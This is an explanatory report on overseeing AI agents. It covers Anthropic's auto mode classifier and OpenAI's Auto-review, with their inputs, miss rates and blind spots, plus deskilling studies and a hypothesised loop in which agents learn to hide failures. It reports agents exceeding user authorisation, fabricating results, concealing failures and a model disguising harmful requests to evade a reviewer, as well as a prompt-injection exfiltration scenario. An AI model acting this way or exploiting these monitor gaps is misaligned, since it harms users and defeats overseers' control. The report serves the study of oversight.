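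These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed both dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Annex III covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

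Many consumer agents will remain outside the high-risk rules even then. The classification depends mostly on a system's intended purpose, and booking hotels is not one of the listed uses. The European Commission recalls an estimate, made while it was preparing its proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, though that was before agents of the current kind existed. The Act, in the text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties, so the customer in London doesn't have to appoint a competent overseer for the trip to Boston.

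A general-purpose agent is harder to classify, because one that books hotels can probably also rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Adding a human approver does not avoid the classification either, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, because the draft treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. The guidelines will not be binding, and the consultation on the draft was open until 23 July 2026. If the final version keeps this approach, builders of consumer agents will have good reason to clearly exclude hiring and similar uses, which would keep their products outside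 Article 14.

A deployer can also bring an agent under the rules by using it for a new purpose. AAIF's guidance for agent builders gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. The employer might then take on the provider's duties as well, because the Act can treat whoever changes a system's purpose in this way as its provider. Other EU laws, including data protection law and the revised Product Liability Directive, still matter for agents outside the high-risk class. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists both among providers' obligations.

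### What builders cannot see

Builders do not know what each user wants. If a customer writes "4/5" and the agent chooses 5 April, builders can see that choice in the trace, but not which day the customer meant. They can still tell that the agent should have asked, and can partly solve the problem by making it ask in such cases.

Privacy limits what builders may read. A month of someone's traces might contain medical appointments, a bank balance and messages to a former spouse. In Anthropic's study of agent use, staff could not read the records themselves, and the software left out any group of similar actions that involved too few customers or too few tool calls. This protects people whose unusual tasks might identify them, but it may hide unusual failures. One compromise is to let users who report a problem share only the trace of that run, though builders would then miss the failures that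 nobody noticed.

Companies that sell a model through an API see even less. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link API requests into sessions, so a booking and its cancellation an hour later may reach it as separate events, and it may never learn that the booking was a mistake. It also can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders go through, or whether a customer's staff later review an agent's work. The travel company could presumably follow whole sessions of its own booking agent, as Anthropic can in Claude Code. So the company that can best see a failure may be unable to change the model that caused it.

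Builders can also learn of problems late. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. For at least a month, the company could not correct the problem because it did not know about it.

A late fix can be no better than leaving users to catch failures themselves. Suppose the million tasks in the invented example run evenly over ten weeks, with 100 failures a week. A fix after four weeks leaves 580 failures, 400 from before the fix and 180 that it doesn't prevent. A fix after eight weeks leaves 860, slightly more than the 850 that would remain if the builder did nothing and users caught their 15% throughout. A later fix also doesn't help someone whose private records an agent has already seen.

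Once a builder knows about a problem, it can do far more than any user. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI reported that it had paused the internal deployment of a model meant for long tasks. A user who refuses a permission prompt stops one action, whereas the pause stopped the model for everyone in the company, whether or not they had noticed anything wrong. It was also an easier decision than withdrawing a product, because OpenAI was both builder and deployer and no outside customer lost access.

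To find problems sooner, someone has to look at more runs while they are in progress. Spending two minutes on each of 100,000 tasks a week would take more than 80 full-time reviewers, so a builder would probably leave most of the reading to software.

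## The case for an automated reviewer

A programmer who works with an agent for an afternoon may see a hundred permission prompts to run tests, fetch web pages or install packages the project already lists. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, and the few harmful ones look much like the rest. By the hundredth prompt, the programmer has probably stopped reading. A classifier, here a model that labels each proposed action "allow" or "block", applies the same rules to the hundredth action as to the first. It can also check actions while the agent is working, on a scale no builder could afford with human staff.

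Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that they have stopped reading the prompts, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Plans probably deserve rejection more often than single commands do, but the 39% figure at least shows that people will say no when a question seems worth their time.

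The case for a classifier is most convincing when the classifier is compared with what people actually do. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off, and in those sessions a classifier adds a check where there was none.

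### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is Anthropic's name for the automated reviewer in Claude Code. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. After that, most file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier for review.

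The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this" can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions (prompt injection). A separate check scans those results and adds a warning to suspicious ones before the agent reads them.

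When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a set of dangerous actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage runs the same input again with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

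In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 5 of them dangerous, only 4 of the 54 alerts were for dangerous actions. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block about 8 actions, 4 of them dangerous.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that went unnoticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, which may make the miss rate look lower than it is. The figures date from March 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the model and the rules.

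### What it blocks

The default rules cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, or affect other people's work, such as releasing software to customers. Some of the rules come from incidents inside Anthropic. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

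Most of these rules don't apply if the user has asked for exactly that action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The reviewer also enforces limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push", unless they were lost when Claude Code summarised a long conversation.

Unlike other blocks, "hard denies" stay in force even if the user asks for the action or the settings contain an exception for it. A user who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, where the agent sends code or secrets outside the user's trusted systems. Companies can add their own, and probably should for anything they never want to happen, because a developer's personal exception can override a company's ordinary block rule.

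Auto mode also suspends very broad allow rules until the user leaves the mode. Many users, tired of prompts, had written rules such as "allow every command that begins with python". A Python program can delete files or send them anywhere, so that rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, stay in force. Even these can let through a harmful option that their author didn't anticipate, so cautious users can choose a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier.

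### After a block

A block doesn't normally interrupt anyone. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The user can find the action in a list of recent blocks and approve it for a retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the manual prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

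At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty mistaken blocks, so chance alone will rarely trigger the second limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. If a run had no person to ask, Anthropic originally ended it after repeated blocks, but the agent now keeps working without the blocked action.

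In the storage case, auto mode would probably stop the deletion of 3,100 files, since mass deletion from cloud storage is on the default list and the manager's request was vague. The agent might then ask, and the manager might reply, "Yes, delete those 3,100 files from the shared drive." The classifier could well treat that as consent. The file list was a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive, so it couldn't detect that the leases were among the files unless the command named them. Auto mode can check whether the manager agreed to the deletion, but it has little ability to detect that the manager is making a mistake.

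### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview on the Team plan and advised using it in isolated environments (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). This was in the week of 23 March 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall 2026, *PSA*). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

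Whether auto mode is the default for enterprise customers depends on the product. In Claude Code, it was still optional for them in August. From version 2.1.283, which was out by early October, it is the starting mode on every plan, including Enterprise, for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode, and any administrator can choose another default or turn auto mode off. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before the wider October change made auto mode the default for their organisations.

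### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give much the same reasons for it as Anthropic. One is that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". They also argue for keeping the reviewer separate from the agent. An agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

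Codex relies first on a sandbox, a boundary that limits which files the agent can change and normally keeps it off the network. Auto-review considers only requests to cross that boundary. In the researchers' illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. The agent finds a safer alternative for 4 of those, and the last 3 go to the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have gone to the user, so the share of actions sent to the user falls from 7.2% to 0.03%.

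| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, standing instructions, tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
| Apparent false alarms | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
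| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session; prompts return | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn; the turn ends |

The detection rates come from different cases, so they don't show which reviewer is better. The difference in what the reviewers receive may matter more. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that typically gets tool results and can look up missing context, though it rarely does. Such a reviewer could notice a folder called "leases" in the manager's file list. It would also read any hostile instructions hidden in the files, which is the risk Anthropic chose to avoid.

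Codex users can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it if users can't override that kind of denial under the policy.

### Misses, and what to compare them with

An obvious objection is that the reviewer also lets dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

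Defenders of automated review reply that the alternative is usually a tired person or no review at all. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. In its engineering post, Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve each action.

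Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. His example is a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that secretly steals data before it runs the tests. Each command looks like routine programming, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop such an attack. He would rather work out how to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

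Sandboxing seems the better protection where it is practical, because it doesn't depend on a classifier recognising the attack. Anthropic objects that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, since each new capability needs configuring and many tasks need the network. Users can combine sandboxing with automated review by turning on Auto-review in Codex, which keeps the sandbox in place, or by running auto mode with Claude Code's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the combination still does not guarantee safety. A model that deliberately hid its aims could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

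### The seller as examiner

Both companies sell the agents that their reviewers check, and both benefit when an agent runs longer without stopping. Anthropic advertises that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It designed the classifier, ran many of the tests itself and commissioned the outside ones. Willison wants more independent confirmation.

The companies have published some unflattering results, including the 17% miss rate. Anthropic lets users print and edit the classifier's rules, and OpenAI has released Auto-review's code and policy. Outsiders can therefore look for bad rules and run their own tests of the reviewers. But they can't easily learn how often a reviewer fails on customers' real work, because the companies hold those records.

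There is also less evidence for the October extension. Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the data it published with the announcement cover only Claude Code. Someone who uses another Claude app to answer email may find a mistake harder to undo than a programmer would.

### Fewer interruptions, less knowledge

People who no longer see each action know less about what the agent has done, and may gradually lose the skill to judge it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at ten in the evening. It worked until five, and the engineer found three proposed code changes in the morning.

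Permission prompts may not have taught the engineer much either. Answering forty requests to run a command doesn't teach him how the program works, and if an automated reviewer handles them, he could spend the time he saves reading the plan and the finished changes. Users may not spend it that way, though. The same engineer often runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to.

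The customers in these accounts still make some decisions themselves. Anthropic chose them to promote the product, so their caution is stronger evidence than their praise. The Nuro engineer returns to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

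Anthropic also still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. An ask rule can require a person's approval for chosen commands while auto mode handles the rest, though it may miss a command written in an unusual way. Users also have to recognise high-stakes work in advance, which the office manager didn't do, having thought the job was a tidy-up.

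## The case for supporting the overseer

All of the arrangements described so far leave some decisions to a person. The office manager decides about the 3,100 files, a travel company's employee clicks through 400 bookings a shift, and auto mode brings back the prompts after repeated blocks. Some researchers argue that clicking "allow" protects nobody unless the person has the means to judge the action, and that builders and deployers must supply those means. On this view, the choice of overseer matters less than what that person can see, how tired they are, and what consequences they face for saying no.

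### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the overseer can change what the system does or what results from it. The office manager has it if refusing the deletion keeps the files. "Pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, don't count, and a correction that reaches the agent after the files are deleted is nearly as useless.

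Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it. The overseer's knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but a prompt that reads "delete 3,100 files?" without folder names gives them too little information.

Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be too dull for a normal person to stay attentive.

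An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their due weight. A recruiter's duty to pick the best candidates may conflict with their duty to watch the software for unfairness. The office manager, who wants a smaller storage bill, has a similar conflict.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, though the law may define responsibility differently. By this definition, a manager who could not have known that the leases were on the list is not morally responsible for losing them, even if the log records the manager's approval. This makes Elish's complaint about misplaced blame more precise.

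The conditions also help with choosing a remedy, because different problems need different remedies. A fuller file list helps a reviewer who can't see the file names, but not one who is exhausted and needs a break. Some remedies can backfire. A duty to explain decisions may make people more attentive, but someone who has to file a report after every refusal may let a doubtful action through. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each condition is enough for a given job, and their account is conceptual rather than experimental.

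### Rules that assume too much

Legislators often write as if overseers already met these conditions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents on algorithms that help governments make decisions, such as whom to release before trial. Some of the policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, some insist on human discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green found that few of them cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the research suggests people can't do it reliably.

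An organization can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's output. Giving that person discretion creates a less obvious problem, because people often override the machine when it is right. Judges in several American jurisdictions regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London trusted the machine too much, and judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. So the power to say no, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power, can make decisions worse when the person using it judges badly.

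Green also argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it can't change any decision, and that if it can, the court's original worries about error and due process remain.

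Human oversight also provides someone to blame when a system fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a bad facial recognition match, the police chief, who had himself put the system's error rate at 96%, blamed sloppy detective work. The detective did investigate badly, but the chief and the vendors had put the system into use.

Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and that people can oversee it in practice, before they adopt it. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it is more accurate than the people they then ask to check it, so he doubts that training and better design can fully fix human oversight.

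That last argument applies only partly to agents. The office manager is slower than the agent but knows about the leases, which the agent does not. Green's evidence also comes mostly from systems that give a single prediction, and some of it is encouraging. Staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County overrode many of its errors. His point about false reassurance seems to apply to agents better. A company that wants to give an agent access to its customer records can say that a person approves every step, and most people will find that reassuring without asking how many steps that person has to approve.

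### How careless approvals might train an agent

Mitchell and colleagues add that oversight can get worse with use, or in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". As people lose the skill and attention that Bainbridge wrote about, they approve more of the agent's actions without checking them. Builders may then take those approvals as a sign that the agent is doing well and train later versions to get more of them.

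An invented example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose an agent can present the same bad plan, which would delete leases, in two ways. If it lists the folders to be deleted, managers refuse half the time. If it says the plan "removes 3,100 unused files and cuts your storage bill", they refuse one time in five. A builder who assumes every approval is careful, and rewards the agent for each one, will reward the summary 80% of the time and the list 50% of the time. Training will then favour the summary, which hides the leases.

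The evidence is much better for some links in this loop than for others.

| Link | What supports it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People lose skill at tasks they delegate | Studies of medicine and of essay writing with chatbots | Some evidence, mostly from outside agents, and mixed |
| Less engaged people approve with less scrutiny | Interviews with developers, users' own accounts, Anthropic's reports about its users | Reasonable, though these sources don't count missed errors |
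| Builders treat approval as success | Training on human feedback is common, and builders often evaluate agents by completion and disapproval rates | The practice exists; its effect on oversight is unmeasured |
| Agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve | Users prefer flattering chatbots; some agents conceal failures | Conjecture, by analogy |
| Such work makes people check less | Users mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy | Indirect |

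Mitchell and colleagues rightly call the loop "potential", because they report no case in which all of it happened. The fourth link is the weakest. In the research they cite, agents that could not finish a task sometimes made up files or presented unsupported results. This shows that agents can hide failures, but not that tired users taught them to. A builder could test the link by training one version of an agent on hurried approvals and another on careful ones, then comparing how much each leaves out of its plans.

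### Losing skill: the colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence for the first link comes from hospitals. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed when it was off.

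Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from about three months before the introduction with those from about three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the introduction (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after it (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

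This study was observational, and the centres' workload rose between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, so the centres went from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload could explain the drop.

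Even with the tool on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the tool arrived. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised the rate to around 34%. The doctors may have become less watchful even when using the tool, or the patients or the workload may have changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unassisted group are already out of practice.

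In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort on spotting polyps may spend more on inspecting the whole bowel, which does no harm as long as somebody keeps the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

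A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% afterwards, but the before-and-after difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

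The Norwegian study is not quite a replication of the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be real but temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. Their result for experienced doctors is hard to reconcile with a lasting drop as large as the Polish one, but it does not rule out a smaller one. They also counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas in the laboratory, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. There is little evidence from other areas of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

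People who use agents every working day resemble the Polish doctors more than the Norwegian ones. If the loss is real and temporary, regular work without the agent might be enough to prevent it. But both studies measured how well doctors did the job themselves. Checking an agent's work is a different skill, so someone could get worse at clearing out folders and still be quite good at noticing the word "leases".

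### Six groups of measures

Mitchell and colleagues list six groups of measures that builders and deployers could adopt. They drew most of the measures from research on automation, psychology and interface design, and did not test them on people overseeing agents.

Strategic friction makes the person think before the agent's proposal can influence them. For example, an office manager might have to type which folders must be kept before seeing the agent's deletion list. A manager who has just typed "leases, staff contracts" will probably look for those names in the list, and is less likely to accept it than if they had seen it first.

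Decision design reserves the overseer's limited attention for choices that need a person. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes at once instead of asking for forty approvals. For example, it could move old files to a holding folder and present the list before deleting anything. Decision design also includes automated checks of anything that doesn't need human judgment, so it overlaps with the case for an automated reviewer.

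Behavioural monitoring measures how well people review. If an employee refuses 5% of bookings in January and 1% in June, the agent may have improved or the employee may have stopped reading. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", can help tell which. The travel company might insert 20 bookings with wrong dates into a week's work and count how many the employee catches. If the employee still catches as many as in January, the agent has probably improved. If the number has dropped sharply, the employee probably needs a break, a different task or retraining.

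The method has an advantage over most measures of oversight, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. But a single week's results are weak evidence about one employee, since catching 12 of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Planted errors must also resemble real ones, or people will learn to spot them, and the software must block a planted booking if the employee approves it. Deployers can test agents in a similar way, for example by asking for a summary of a file they have deleted and checking whether the agent reports that it's missing.

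Training covers which mistakes to expect and how to notice one's own attention fading. It also includes the regular hands-on work that Bainbridge recommended. For example, the office manager might clear one department's folders by hand every few months. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled practice for doctors with the AI switched off. They also recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, since a good combined score can hide the fact that a doctor struggles without it.

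Because everyone gets tired, employers can adjust overseers' workloads and schedules. The travel company could move an employee from approving bookings to answering complaints after an hour. An hour is still longer than the half-hour limit from the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, but it is much better than a whole shift.

Role design covers who reviews an agent's work and what they gain by approving it. An employee who earns a bonus for every completed booking should not decide whether the bookings are correct. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which combines workshops with theories of work design, suggests that a satisfying job can also motivate people to do it well.

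The last three groups mostly depend on having an employer. A freelancer has nobody to rotate with, and a customer booking a hotel is unlikely to practise booking hotels by hand. Roles can't be separated when the person who wants the result is also the only person watching. Most of the help for people who work alone has to come from the builder, who can design the agent to slow them down at the right moments and ask fewer, better questions.

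Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining the measures, partly because breaks, rotation and planted errors still work after the overseer's judgment has declined. Someone too tired to notice a wrong date may also be too tired to notice that they need a rest, so breaks have to be scheduled in advance.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that people will adapt. They learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and may learn the same about agents, in which case builders would be designing for a temporary problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects, and that people already report losing focus. The distinction between results and actions is a good one.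 The reports of lost focus are weaker evidence, since they include a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. The Norwegian trial also gives some support to the view that people will adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several tools, but they disagree with those who think better explanations, fuller logs and clearer traces would solve the whole problem. Explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and an explanation can make a bad action look more trustworthy. A better screen also doesn't shorten a reviewer's shift or provide knowledge the reviewer lacks. Their argument seems right about organisations, though experiments would have to show how much better displays could achieve.

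The most ambitious objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that current rules require oversight, and that users want different and sometimes conflicting things. They also doubt that training on user ratings can make systems this reliable, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less careful. That doubt depends on the conjectural part of their loop, but the point about users' differing needs does not, since even a perfectly obliging agent would have to find out whether this particular company still needs its old leases.

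### Friction and surveillance

Users may not want this help. Mitchell and colleagues concede that early evidence suggests people like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance. A builder that adds friction may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Claude Code users have already readily switched prompts off. The friction may last only where it is rare enough for users to tolerate or where an employer requires it.

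Monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A company that records how long each employee looks at a booking, and how many planted errors they miss, can use the same records to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Employees who expect that will protect their scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people are judged by it. If the company requires at least ten seconds per booking, employees can wait ten seconds and click "confirm" without reading. If it punishes them for missing planted errors, they may refuse anything slightly odd, and customers will wait longer for valid bookings.

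Deployers could reduce the risk by reporting only team results and keeping them out of performance reviews. But a team average doesn't show which employee has stopped noticing wrong dates and needs a break.

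## How often people catch a dangerous action

Planted errors can also show how often people in general catch a dangerous action. Anthropic published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. Participants let most of the dangerous commands through.

### The experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

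The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue explains only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands. If they had kept up the early refusal rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and more than four-fifths would still have gone through. Each tester also got only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached fifty prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

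### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also compared auto mode's decisions with the testers' decisions, command by command. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

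Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a human decision on every command would have stopped six more.

The testers were also least useful where auto mode failed. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses. Presumably some commands were harder for both to recognize as dangerous.

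A person might add more than half a percentage point if they received only a few doubtful cases a day and could spend longer on each than these testers, who reviewed a stream of prompts. If that person caught half of the 116 misses, the combined rate would rise to 94.5%. But the experiment gives no evidence that people would do so well, since even the testers who saw the command early mostly approved it.

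The calculation also fails when the person has information that the classifier lacks. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so nobody needed private knowledge to refuse them. But in the storage example, only the office manager knows about the leases, so a classifier could miss the problem every time.

Adding a person can also make things worse. The 89.6% figure assumes that either reviewer can stop a command. If the person can overrule the classifier and approves the same 800 commands, detection falls back to 13.6%. People would probably take more care over a command that a classifier had just blocked, but the experiment didn't test this.

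### Weak points in the design

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the result in a product announcement without listing the commands or describing the testers' tasks. It is also unclear who the testers were. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while the caption of a chart that Willison reproduced calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because someone who tests websites for a living may not know what a shell command does.

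The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose own database is at risk may well read more carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and developers at work have deadlines. Overall, the artificial setting probably made people look worse at catching dangerous actions than they are, though nobody knows by how much.

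The experiment also planted only one kind of error. Real accidents often start with a command that looks harmless and does something unexpected. People and classifiers would both probably do worse on these commands than on blatantly dangerous ones. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each shell command in a sandbox first, so that a reviewing model can judge its observed effects. The system can then undo whatever the command did.

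Auto mode's miss rate varies with the test. It was 11% in this experiment and 17% on Anthropic's earlier set of real overreaching actions. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic worked with, it was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier and 7% afterwards. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, tested it on another hard case, tasks that deliberately leave it unclear what the user has authorised.

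A bigger limitation is that Anthropic reports only what happened to the dangerous commands. A reviewer that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones and still be useless. Anthropic's March test found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but that was an earlier version on different commands, and there is no such figure for the testers. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same 13.6% rate as dangerous ones, their refusals were no better than guesses, but if they refused almost no harmless commands, at least some of them were reading what they were asked to approve.

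### Two independent studies

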